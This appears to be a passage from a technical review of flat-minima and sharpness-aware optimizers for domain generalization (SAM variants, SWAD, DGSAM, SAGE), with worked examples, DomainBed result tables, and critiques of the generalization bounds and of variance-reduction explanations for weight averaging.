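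Within a radius $\rho$ of the current weights, the loss can't rise by more than $\rho$ times the steepest slope. First-order flatness, which limits the slope, is therefore stricter than zeroth-order flatness, which limits the rise. It also takes more computation to optimize, and practical methods for either kind rely on approximations that weaken their effect. *Flatness Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore proposes a method that optimizes both at once without computing the Hessian. The paper also proves that the method controls the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

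Neither SAGM nor FAD accounts for differences between domains. If three domains have gradients of length 10, 1 and 1, the pooled gradient points in nearly the same direction as the first domain's, and so does SAM's perturbation. In 2024, *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts* attributed part of SAM's poor performance to this imbalance. Domains converge at different rates, and those still far from convergence influence the perturbation too much.

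The remedy, DISAM, penalizes the variance of the domain losses when it computes the perturbation. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance over $S$ domains, the perturbation follows the gradient

$$\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big[1-2\lambda(L_i-\bar L)\big]\nabla L_i,$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and $\lambda=0.5$, the three domains get weights of 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6. The domain with the highest loss counts least in the uphill move, which leaves it freer to converge during the descent.

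SAM perturbs only the weights, but unknown domain inconsistency minimization (UDIM) also perturbs the training images to imitate unknown domains. It then tries to make the loss around the current weights behave similarly on the original and altered images. The idea is that a minimum that is flat on both is more likely to be flat on a new domain. UDIM's benefit depends on how well the altered images represent the real shift, and slightly altered photographs may still differ greatly from pencil sketches.

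### Flat in total but sharp in every domain

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DGSAM* that SAM measures the wrong sharpness for domain generalization. SAM looks for flat minima of the average loss over the training domains, and that average can be flat even where no individual domain's loss is flat.

Suppose a model has one weight, $x$, and its losses on two domains are $|x-1|$ and $|x+1|$. As $x$ increases from −1 to 1, the first loss falls at the same rate as the second rises, so the mean of the two losses stays at 1. At $x=0$, moving 0.5 to the left raises the first domain's loss from 1 to 1.5, and moving 0.5 to the right does the same to the second. With $\rho=0.5$, each domain's loss therefore has a sharpness of 0.5, but the mean loss has a sharpness of 0. Song and colleagues call such points fake flat minima.

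Flatness in every domain does guarantee flatness in total. With $s_i(\theta)$ as the sharpness of domain $i$ and $s(\theta)$ as that of the total loss,

$$s(\theta)\ \le\ \frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}s_i(\theta),$$

because the total loss has to use one perturbation for all domains, while each $s_i$ uses the worst one for its own domain. The reverse does not hold, as the example shows. If there were another region where both losses stayed constant at 1, SAM's objective would give it the same score as the fake flat minimum.

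The difference could matter on a new domain, because the slopes cancel only for one mixture of the two domains. If the new domain behaved like a mixture of 70% of the first and 30% of the second, its loss would have a slope of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. In a region where both domains' losses are flat, the loss of every mixture would be flat too, but a domain unlike any mixture of the training domains could still have a steep slope there.

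DGSAM tries to reduce the sharpness of the individual domains by perturbing the weights for each domain in turn. One update has five steps:

1. Take a batch from each of the $S$ training domains and put the domains in random order.
2. Compute the first domain's gradient at the current weights and move a distance $\rho$ uphill along it.
3. Compute the second domain's gradient at this new point and move another $\rho$ along that one. Continue in the same way through all the domains.
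4. Compute the first domain's gradient once more at the final point, since its earlier gradient came from unperturbed weights.
5. Return to the original weights and take a descent step using the gradients collected along the way.

DGSAM moves uphill by the same distance for each domain, so a domain with a large gradient can't dominate the perturbation as it can in SAM. DGSAM also still moves when the domains' gradients cancel. In the example with $|x-1|$ and $|x+1|$, the two gradients sum to zero between −1 and 1, which leaves SAM with no direction to move in, but DGSAM can still follow each domain's gradient separately.

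The procedure saves time by using gradients twice, first to choose the next uphill move and then in the descent step. With $S$ training domains, DGSAM computes $S+1$ gradients per update, each on one batch from one domain, while SAM computes $2S$ and ERM computes $S$. Four of the five DomainBed datasets have three training domains, so DGSAM needs four gradient computations, SAM six and ERM three. DomainNet has five training domains, so DGSAM needs six, SAM ten and ERM five.

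This saving in computation also makes DGSAM an approximation. It computes most of the gradients in its descent step at points where the loss is higher for other domains, but not necessarily for the domain whose gradient is being computed. Song and colleagues still report that DGSAM lowers sharpness across the individual domains.

Foret and colleagues found in their original work that when they split each batch among several processors, SAM worked better if each processor computed its own perturbation than if all of them shared one. Those sub-batches did not correspond to domains, so part of DGSAM's advantage may come from using several small perturbations instead of one. Running DGSAM's procedure on random groups of images would show how large that part is.

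### Comparing the optimizers on DomainBed

The averages below come from the table in *DGSAM*. They give out-of-domain accuracy on the five datasets with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| SAM | 64.5 |
| FAD | 65.3 |
| DISAM | 65.9 |
| SAGM | 66.1 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| DGSAM | 67.2 |

In the table by Song and colleagues, every variant scores higher than SAM, and only DGSAM scores higher than averaging the weights of an ordinary run. These comparisons are tentative because some of the scores, marked in the table, come from earlier papers. The averages for SAM and SWAD are those Cha and colleagues published in 2021.

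Copying scores saves a great deal of computation, but the methods then differ in more than their optimizers, because each research group chooses its own hyperparameter ranges, training length and validation frequency. The published averages for ERM alone on these five datasets, all with a ResNet-50 and a random starting classifier, run from 63.3% to 64.6%. That 1.3-point range is more than four times DGSAM's lead over SWAD and larger than the gap between FAD and SAGM, so the table can't rank methods that are this close. DGSAM's 2.7-point lead over SAM is harder to attribute to differences in setup, though a comparison within one code base would be more convincing.

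SAM's score is in one respect better supported than DGSAM's, because it comes from Cha and colleagues, who did not invent SAM. DGSAM's score comes from its own designers, and designers usually have more reason to tune a new method carefully than to tune its rivals.

Copied baselines cause a larger problem in *FedTAIL*, which extends sharpness minimization from domains to classes. Gupta and colleagues compute a separate perturbation for each class so that rare classes don't end up at sharp minima. They report 90.2% on PACS with a ResNet-50, well above the methods compared with DGSAM on DomainBed. But ERM scores only 80.8% in their table, compared with about 85% under the DomainBed protocol, and the table includes neither SAM nor SWAD. The method also multiplies each class's loss by $1/(1+\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of that class's Hessian. This gives sharp classes less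 weight, although the stated aim is to give them more.

Flatness-seeking optimizers do not have to compute extra gradients. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates*, use a large learning rate, which tends to carry the weights out of narrow valleys. A large rate alone prevents the network from converging. They therefore train a fast copy of the weights for $k$ steps and move the slow weights only part of the way toward it:

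$$\theta_{i+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_i+\alpha\,\theta_i^{k}.$$

This technique, called Lookahead, takes about as much computation as ERM. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a network for 15 steps on the same data, one with the usual learning rate and one with a rate ten times higher. They compared each copy's internal features on an unseen domain with those of the starting network, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical features. The similarity was 0.98 with the usual rate and 0.59 with the high rate. The high rate thus produces more varied weights as well as favoring flat regions, so either effect could explain an improvement in accuracy. All these kinds of optimizers can also be combined with weight averaging.

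### Methods from 2026

*Navigating the Flatlands* (2026) addresses the two weaknesses that DISAM and DGSAM identified, unequal domains and a perturbation that covers too little of the neighborhood around the weights. It scales each domain's influence on the perturbation by that domain's current loss. It then tests several directions around the weights, because a minimum that is flat along the gradient can still be sharp in other directions.

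*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) introduces LE-SAM, which changes how SAM sets the size of its perturbation. SAM moves the weights the same distance at every step, however steep the slope is. LE-SAM instead chooses the perturbation so that the linear estimate of the rise in loss is always the same, and any rise beyond that reflects curvature. In tests with only one training domain, LE-SAM beat SAM by 2.18 points on PACS and 0.84 on VLCS. Both methods were built on ERM++, an improved version of plain training, which makes the comparison more demanding than one with ordinary ERM. The network was a small ResNet-18, without pretraining for VLCS, so the scores are weak evidence for how LE-SAM would perform in the usual DomainBed setup.

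*DASM* (2026), a paper on detecting messages hidden in voice streams, criticizes DISAM and DGSAM for imposing the same smoothness on all the weights. The evidence of a hidden message is extremely faint and varies across domains, so uniform smoothing could erase the features a detector needs. This objection probably applies less to photographs and sketches, where the objects are easy to see.

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, give the most general argument that flatness of the total loss isn't enough. They imagine that the $K$ training domains are random draws from a population of domains and ask how much worse a trained model will do on the whole population than the best possible model would. If random noise of size $\sigma$ also disturbs the trained weights, the expected excess loss is approximately

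$$\frac{1}{2K}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\bar H),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian and $\Sigma_g$ measures how much the domains' gradients differ. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is small when the loss is flat. The first term contains the inverse of the Hessian, so for a given amount of disagreement between domains it grows as the loss becomes flatter.

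An example with one weight shows why. Let each domain's loss be $\tfrac12hw^2+bw$, where $b$ is 1 in half of the domains and −1 in the other half. Take three training domains and $\sigma=0.5$.

| Curvature $h$ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.01 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

When $h$ is 0.1, the domains' minima are far apart, at −10 and 10, so three domains give a poor estimate of the best weight for the whole population. When $h$ is 10, the minima are close together, at −0.1 and 0.1, but a little noise in the weight raises the loss a lot. Ballas and Diou prove that neither term limits the other, so an optimizer that reduces only one of them may leave the other large.

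The formula requires domains to be random draws from a population, which the four styles in PACS hardly are. It also requires the average loss to curve upward in every direction, but large networks usually have many directions in which the loss barely changes.

Their algorithm, SAGE, has a part for each term. For flatness, it changes how SAM perturbs each layer. If a layer's gradient matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, SAM moves ten times as far in the first direction as in the second, while SAGE moves equally far in both. For agreement between domains, it adds random noise to the descent step. The noise is proportional to $1-C$, where $C$ is the average cosine between the domains' gradients, so it disappears when all the gradients point the same way. Ballas and Diou acknowledge that they have not proved that either part reduces its corresponding term.

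They tested SAGE by fine-tuning a vision transformer from CLIP on the five DomainBed datasets.

| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 75.5 |
| SAM | 76.2 |
| SAGM | 76.4 |
| DISAM | 76.5 |
| BOA, starting from SAM | 78.1 |
| SAGE | 78.9 |

BOA follows low-loss paths between different solutions rather than looking for local flatness. Ballas and Diou copied every score except their own from the 2026 paper that introduced BOA. The older methods score closer together here than in the ResNet-50 table, with DISAM 0.3 points above SAM instead of 1.4.

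SAGE's 3.4-point lead over ERM also reflects both a new optimizer and a new experimental setup. On Office-Home, Ballas and Diou ran SAGE and Muon themselves but copied the scores for ERM (84.1%) and SAM (85.4%). SAGE scored 87.1%, which fell to 86.8% without the noise meant to make the domains agree and to 86.3% without the equalized perturbation. Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the gradient in a similar way but does not search for flat minima, scored 85.5%, about the same as SAM.

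## The case that flat minima explain the gains

Cha and colleagues designed SWAD to find flat minima, and they credit flatness for its accuracy on unseen domains. The intuition is that a loss surface depends on the data as well as the weights, so its valleys shift somewhat when sketches replace photographs. A model at the bottom of a wide valley is then still near the bottom, while a model in a narrow valley may end up high on a steep wall.

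Suppose the loss follows either a flat curve, $w^2$, or a sharp one, $100w^2$. If the minimum shifts by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum becomes 0.01 on the flat curve and 1 on the sharp one. If it shifts by 0.3, the losses are 0.09 and 9, so the advantage of flatness grows with the square of the shift. Izmailov and colleagues earlier used similar reasoning for ordinary test sets, where the loss surface shifts only a little. Cha and colleagues conjecture that flatness matters more in domain generalization because the loss surfaces of different domains differ more.

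### Robust risk and the two theorems

Their theory concerns robust risk minimization, which means choosing the weights with the lowest robust loss. Let $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$ be the average loss over the training domains. The robust loss $\hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)$ is the highest value of this loss within a distance $\gamma$ of $\theta$. With a suitable $\gamma$, the weights that minimize the robust loss should lie near a flat minimum.

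The first theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that one correct labeling rule holds in every domain. It therefore covers diversity shift but not correlation shift, although Cha and colleagues note that a term for differing labels would be easy to add. Let there be $m$ training images from $I$ domains $\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_I$, and let $\mathcal T$ be the unseen domain. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any weights $\theta$ satisfy

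$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal T}(\theta) < \hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal T)+\max_{k}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The robust training loss is the only term on the right that depends on the learned weights. It is low if the model fits the training domains well and still fits them when its weights move by up to $\gamma$.

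The divergence term measures how different the new domain's images are. $\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal T)$ is twice the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for the same set of images. If 90% of photographs contain some color and no sketch does, half the divergence between them is at least 0.9. Half the divergence reaches its maximum of 1 when the domains have no images in common.

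The confidence term accounts for having only a sample of $m$ images. $N$ is the number of small balls needed to cover the space of weights, which is $(\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)/\gamma)^d$ rounded up, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$ is the diameter of the space. The VC dimension $v_k$ measures how many different labelings the networks in ball $k$ can produce.

The proof has two steps:

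1. Moving from the training distribution to the new domain raises the loss by at most half the divergence. This holds for any weights at all.
2. In each ball of diameter $\gamma$, the true loss on the training domains is close to the loss on the sample, with high probability. Adding up the chances of failure extends this to all $N$ balls at once. Any $\theta$ lies in some ball, and every point in that ball is within $\gamma$ of $\theta$. The true loss at $\theta$ therefore can't exceed the worst sampled loss within $\gamma$ by more than the confidence term.

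The second theorem compares the minimizer of the robust loss, $\hat\theta^\gamma$, with the best possible model for the new domain:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal T}(\hat\theta^\gamma)-\min_{\theta'}\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal T}(\theta')\ \le\ \Big[\hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}_{\mathcal D}(\hat\theta^\gamma)-\min_{\theta''}\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\mathcal D}(\theta'')\Big]+\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D_i,\mathcal T)+\text{two confidence terms}.$$

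The bracket measures how much the lowest achievable training loss rises when flatness is required. If the lowest ordinary training loss is 0.02 and the lowest robust loss is 0.05, the bracket is 0.03. It is zero if one of the deepest minima is also flat out to the radius $\gamma$. The theorem adds a guarantee that choosing flat weights raises the loss on the new domain only slightly when a deep, wide minimum exists. The divergence now counts in full because the proof has to pass from the training domains to the new one and back.

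Neither theorem involves weight averaging. SWAD never computes the robust loss, and Cha and colleagues call it a heuristic approximation with no theoretical guarantee of finding flat minima. They therefore also need evidence that the averaged weights lie in flat minima.

### Flatness measurements on PACS

To measure flatness, they moved a trained model's weights a distance $\gamma$ in random directions and recorded the average rise in loss:

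$$\mathcal F_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\|\theta'-\theta\|=\gamma}\big[\mathcal E(\theta')-\mathcal E(\theta)\big].$$

"SWAD: Domain Generalization by Seeking Flat Minima" measures flatness by how much the loss rises when a model's weights are perturbed. It estimates each value from 100 random perturbations and repeats the measurement at several radii, on both the training domains and the unseen one, with each of the four PACS domains held out in turn. SAM and SWA gave flatter solutions than ERM on average, and SWAD gave the flattest in every experiment.

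The order from flattest to sharpest was SWAD, SWA, SAM and ERM, and average accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets fell in the same order. Cha and colleagues count this as further evidence. The two orders do not match on every dataset, since SAM scored highest of the four on VLCS and lowest on Terra Incognita.

They also plotted the loss across the plane defined by the weights at steps 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 of an ERM run. For all four held-out domains, the three ERM solutions lay at the edge of a flat basin in the training loss. Their average lay near the center, both in the plot of the training loss and in the plot for the unseen domain.

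The maps alone are weaker evidence of flatness than they look. The mean of three points always lies in the middle of the triangle they form, and any bowl-shaped loss is lower there. On the bowl $w^2$, weights of −1 and 1 have a loss of 1 and their average has a loss of 0, yet the curvature is the same everywhere. Random steps of 0.5 raise the loss by 0.25 on average, whether they start from the average or from one of the original weights. Random perturbations therefore provide evidence that the maps can't. If averages have a lower $\mathcal F_\gamma$ than single solutions, the surface must curve less around them, as in a basin with a flat floor and rising walls.

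The measurements show that averaged models tolerate random noise in the weights, but they still don't directly test the quantity in the theoretical bound. The theorems use the worst perturbation, while $\mathcal F_\gamma$ averages over random ones. Near a minimum with Hessian $H$, the average rise in loss is about $\gamma^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/2d$ and the worst is about $\gamma^2\lambda_{\max}/2$. If only one of 23 million directions were steep, the worst rise would be 23 million times the average, and 100 random perturbations would almost certainly miss it. Cha and colleagues chose the average because a finite sample gives an unbiased estimate of it but not of the maximum.

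Cha and colleagues also tested whether SWAD simply generalizes better everywhere. They set aside part of the PACS training domains as a test set and compared SWAD with methods known to help on ordinary test data, including CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another.

| Method | In-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 84.8 |
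| CutMix | 97.6 | 83.8 |
| SAM | 97.4 | 85.5 |
| SWA | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| SWAD | 97.7 | 87.1 |

CutMix and SWAD perform almost equally in-domain but differ by 3.3 points on unseen domains, so ordinary generalization alone cannot explain the gap. Flatness might explain it, but the results for SAM weaken that explanation. SAM also found flatter solutions than ERM, yet its small gain on unseen domains was not statistically significant.

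### A change of data as a change of weights

The opening intuition treats a new domain as if it moved the loss surface sideways. Zhang and colleagues give this a formula, which they take from *GA-SAM*, a 2022 paper on a variant of SAM. Let $\theta_S^*$ be the best weights for the training domains and $\theta_T^*$ the best for the new one. For weights near both,

$$\mathcal L(\theta;\mathcal T)\approx\mathcal L(\theta+\theta_S^*-\theta_T^*;\mathcal D)+C,$$

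where $C$ is the difference between the two lowest losses. Suppose the training loss is $(w-1)^2$ and the loss on the new domain is $(w-1.3)^2+0.2$. A model trained to $w=1$ has a loss of 0.29 on the new domain. That is the training loss at $w=0.7$, which is 0.09, plus the constant 0.2. The shift in the data has the same effect as moving the weight by 0.3, and a model that tolerates such moves in every direction will tolerate this one.

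Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss along the line between the two optima, with art paintings as the unseen domain of PACS. Shifting the training curve brought it close to the real test curve. This checks only one line for one domain, but it supports the idea that the loss curve moves sideways between training and test.

Here flatness and domain shift do interact, since a bigger shift requires a wider valley. But the formula works only if the two surfaces have about the same shape. If the loss on the new domain were $100(w-1.3)^2+0.2$, the model at $w=1$ would have a loss of 9.2, and we couldn't have predicted this from the flat training curve. The PACS measurements support the argument on this point, because the averages were flatter on the unseen domain too. Flatness also can't reduce $C$, the part of the loss that remains even at the new domain's optimum.

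Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, prove a related result for single images. If a model multiplies its input by a weight of 2, changing the input from 3 to 3.1 raises the output from 6 to 6.2. Raising the weight to about 2.067 while keeping the input at 3 has the same effect. For networks in general, their theorem matches every input change of size $\gamma$ with a weight change no larger than $\gamma\,\sigma^{x}_{\max}/\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}$, maximized over the training images. The ratio is the output's greatest sensitivity to the input divided by its least sensitivity to the weights. The theorem also matches weight changes with input changes.

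The weight change that matches a change in the input depends on the image. With a weight of 2 and an input of 1, changing the input to 1.1 has the same effect as raising the weight to 2.2. A flat minimum guarantees a low average loss when the same weight change applies to all the images, but a new domain alters each image differently. A model at a flat minimum could therefore still fail when every image changes slightly. The opposite inference is safer. If the loss stays low on all slightly altered images, it also stays low when the weights change slightly. Yoo and Yoon need this second inference for their main claim, that augmentations which produce many images close to the originals lead to flatter minima.

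### Flatness and shift in SWAD's bound

According to the sideways-shift intuition, flatness should help more when a domain is further from the training data. SWAD's bound doesn't include this effect, because the robust loss and the divergence are separate terms added together. If a flatter solution lowers the robust loss from 0.30 to 0.20, the bound falls by 0.10 both for new photographs from the training domains and for sketches. The proof uses flatness only to control the loss on the training domains, and the step from there to a new domain is the same for sharp and flat models.

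With the error rate as the loss, SWAD and CutMix had in-domain errors of 2.3% and 2.4%. Adding half the divergence to each, as the proof does, gives almost the same limit on their errors in a new domain. SWAD's greater flatness doesn't lower its limit, because the theorem uses flatness only to estimate the in-domain error, which the experiment has already measured. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the actual error on unseen domains was 12.9% for SWAD and 16.2% for CutMix.

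A defender of flatness could accept that it helps equally on all new data, whether from the training domains or unseen ones. This claim is weaker than the conjecture that flatness matters more under domain shift. Some results fit the weaker claim, including those of Arpit and colleagues on Office-Home, where the simple moving average gained more on the training domains than on unseen ones.

The divergence term is also very large on PACS. Ye and colleagues estimated the dataset's diversity shift at 0.81, and half the divergence must be at least as large as the diversity shift. If their rough estimate is right, the theorem can't guarantee an error below about 81%, even for a perfectly flat model with no training error, while ERM's actual error is about 15%. No training method can reduce the divergence term, because it is measured on the images, not on the features a network extracts from them.

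### The size of the confidence term

The confidence term makes the bound vacuous for any network of realistic size. A ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, and a PACS run has about 6,000 training images. Suppose, generously, that the space of weights is only $e\approx2.72$ times as wide as the radius $\gamma$. Then $\ln N$ is 23 million, and the term is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{23{,}000{,}000}{6{,}000}}\approx 62.$$

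The loss itself can't exceed 1. Lowering the figure from 62 to 0.1 would take 2.3 billion training images. The theorem in the paper's appendix has $2m$ instead of $m$ under the root, which lowers the figure from 62 to about 44.

A larger radius doesn't make the bound informative. For the term to fall to 1 with 6,000 images, the radius $\gamma$ would have to be within 0.03% of the diameter of the whole space. The robust loss would then be the worst loss over nearly every setting of the weights, including useless ones.

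Cha and colleagues acknowledge a related defect. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the robust loss becomes the ordinary training loss, so the confidence term should approach the one for ERM, but it goes to infinity. They attribute this to the looseness of the union bound, a step in the proof that adds up the chances of failure over all the balls, rather than to robust risk minimization itself. They also point out that the SAM theorem of Foret and colleagues behaves the same way.

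That defense of the objective is fair, because a loose bound isn't evidence that flatness fails. But the looseness isn't confined to tiny radii. A limit of 62 on a number that can't exceed 1 holds for every model, sharp or flat, so it gives no reason to prefer the flatter one. Yoo and Yoon reuse the same form for their generalization bound, with a separate divergence term and a count of balls that grows exponentially with the number of weights, so both objections apply to it as well.

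### Robustness as a link between sharpness and shift

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, also find SWAD's theory insufficient, describing it as little more than a union bound on an older result. They begin with changes to the input. Divide all possible labeled images into $K$ cells, so that the model's losses on a training image and on any other image in the same cell differ by at most $\epsilon$. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of $n$ training and $n$ test images that fall in cell $i$, and let $M$ be the largest possible loss. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

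$$\mathcal L_T\le\hat{\mathcal L}_S+M\sum_{i=1}^{K}|p_i-q_i|+2\epsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For example, three cells might have training shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and test shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The sum of the absolute differences is then 0.2. A shift that only moves images within a cell doesn't change this sum.

This bound largely avoids the objection that flatness and shift don't interact. If a model has nearly the same loss on a horse in bright light and in dim light, both images can share a cell, and a change in lighting adds at most a small amount to the bound through $\epsilon$. A less robust model requires smaller cells, some of which contain images from only one domain, so the same change in lighting makes the sum larger. For the bound to stay small under a shift as large as photographs to sketches, though, photographs and sketches would have to share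 cells. The model would then already need similar losses on both, which is close to what the theory was supposed to explain.

The confidence term also improves, because it depends on the number of cells rather than the number of weights, but it is still too large to be useful. In their synthetic test, Zou and colleagues use 1,000 cells and 500 training points, which makes the term about five times the maximum loss. With the 6,000 training images of PACS, the term would fall below the maximum loss only if fewer than about 480 cells covered every possible image.

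A further theorem connects robustness with sharpness, which they define as

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

Including the squared length of the weights addresses an older objection by Dinh and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also mention, that rescaling a network can change its flatness without changing its output. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ computes the same function with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. For an input and a target of 1, the curvature of the squared loss in $a$ is 2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Multiplying by $a^2$ gives 2 in both cases. SWAD's robust loss has no such correction, though this probably matters less for runs that start from the same pretrained weights.

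The theorem limits $\epsilon$ to

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2L^2}\Big(c\,\kappa+\frac{4\rho}{3}\Big).$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the curvature of the loss changes as the input moves within a cell, and $\rho/L$ limits the distance from the cell's worst training example to a point of lowest loss. The factor $c$ depends on the amount of data and the size of the network. Lower sharpness therefore lowers the limit on $\epsilon$. But the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 is very different, and Zou and colleagues say the field still needs a theorem for more general models with fewer assumptions.

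Their ridge regression example goes beyond such networks but supports the case less than it first appears to. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They trained the model on 50 points and then gradually rotated the true coefficients until the relation between input and output had almost reversed. A larger penalty gave a lower $\kappa$ and a smaller loss under this shift. However, the penalty adds curvature to the loss, so $\kappa$ falls only because the coefficients shrink. Smaller coefficients also give smaller predictions, which are less wrong when the correct answers change sign, and this explains the smaller loss without any appeal to flatness. For example, if the answer changes from 1 to −1, the squared error is 3.61 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.25 for a prediction of 0.5.

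Zou and colleagues' tests on real images don't depend on the theorem's assumptions. They trained 60 ERM models for each held-out domain of PACS and 18 on tissue slides from several hospitals, and measured the sharpness of each model's last layer. Sharper models tended to be less accurate on the unseen domain. But the models differed in hyperparameters as well as random seeds, so a poor learning rate, for instance, could have made some of them both sharper and less accurate.

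## The case that averaging works by reducing variance

Networks that agree on almost every photograph from the training domains can still disagree about a sketch. According to the variance explanation, averaging helps because it cancels much of this disagreement. An ensemble averages the networks' predictions directly, and a weight average gives nearly the same predictions as an ensemble, so the explanation covers both methods. Arpit and colleagues count this as an advantage over the flatness explanation, which is harder to apply to ensembles.

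### How closely a weight average matches an ensemble

When models lie close together in weight space, the first-order differences between them cancel in the average. The next term of the Taylor expansion gives the remaining gap:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f(x;\theta_m)-f(x;\bar\theta)\approx\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta_m-\bar\theta)^\top\nabla^2f(x;\bar\theta)\,(\theta_m-\bar\theta).$$

For example, take a model with one weight $w$ and output $w^2$. Weights of 0.9 and 1.1 give outputs of 0.81 and 1.21, so the ensemble's output is 1.01, while the averaged weight gives 1, a gap of 0.01. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2, twice as far from their mean, the ensemble's output is 1.04 and the gap is four times as large. The gap depends on the second derivatives of the network's output, not of its loss, so a small gap doesn't require a flat minimum.

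The simple moving average takes in weights from nearly a whole run, which might be too far apart for their average to approximate an ensemble. Arpit and colleagues checked one run on Terra Incognita, using 16 checkpoints spaced 300 steps apart and 1,000 images from the unseen camera location. The second-order term clustered near zero, while the class scores covered a much wider range. They did not measure the higher-order terms, but Ramé and colleagues compared weight averages with ensembles directly. For sets of two to nine models on the art domains of Office-Home and PACS, the two methods had similar accuracy, with weight averaging slightly ahead.

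### Bias and variance with the usual classification loss

Arpit and colleagues treat the training set as a random draw from the training domains and test on a different domain. Let $f$ be the prediction of one trained network and $\bar f$ that of an ensemble of infinitely many. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\big]=\mathrm{CE}(y,\bar f)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f,f)\big].$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

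Suppose training is equally likely to produce a network that gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 or one that gives it 0.2, and the image shows a horse. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61, with a mean of 0.86. Averaging the class scores gives "horse" 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The difference, 0.35, is the mean KL divergence of the two networks from the ensemble. (The identity is exact only for ensembles that average class scores, as theirs do.)

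KL divergence is never negative, so the infinite ensemble can't have a higher loss than the average single run. Six networks are too few to remove all the variance. Arpit and colleagues suggest that this is why replacing each member with a moving average improved their ensembles. They acknowledge that averaging can't do more than remove the variance.

The identity holds for every test set, including new photographs from the training domains, so it doesn't by itself imply that averaging should help more on an unseen domain. That conclusion requires an argument that variance grows under domain shift.

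### The four terms of DiWA's decomposition

Ramé and colleagues work with squared error and adapt a decomposition that Ueda and Nakano derived for ensembles in 1996. If the $M$ averaged models come from identically distributed runs, the expected error of their weight average on the unseen domain is

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2(x,y)+\frac1M\mathrm{var}(x)+\frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{cov}(x)\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

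Averaging leaves the bias unchanged, because an average of $M$ runs has the same expected prediction as one run. The covariance measures how much two runs tend to err in the same direction. It appears because the variance of a mean of $M$ predictions contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, all divided by $M^2$. The last term, locality, accounts for the difference between the weight average and the ensemble. In this term, $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the average and the model furthest from it.

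The table applies the formula, without the locality term, to two invented cases. In the first, the squared bias is 0.05, the variance 0.10 and the covariance 0.04. In the second, these values are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.015.

| Models averaged | Error when variance is large | Error when bias is large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.102 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 0.093 | 0.315 |
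| No limit | 0.090 | 0.315 |

Averaging twenty models removes 38% of the error in the first case and 1.5% in the second. *A General Weighting Theory for Ensemble Learning* (2025) similarly argues that a plain average can't improve stable learners such as splines much, because their variance is already small.

The three main terms can also be written as

$$\mathrm{bias}^2+\mathrm{cov}+\frac{\mathrm{var}-\mathrm{cov}}{M},$$

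which is a floor plus a part that shrinks as $1/M$. The covariance can't exceed the variance, so averaging never raises the expected error above that of a single run, apart from the locality term. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) derives the same kind of floor for merged weights. If each model's weights have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance after merging can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$.

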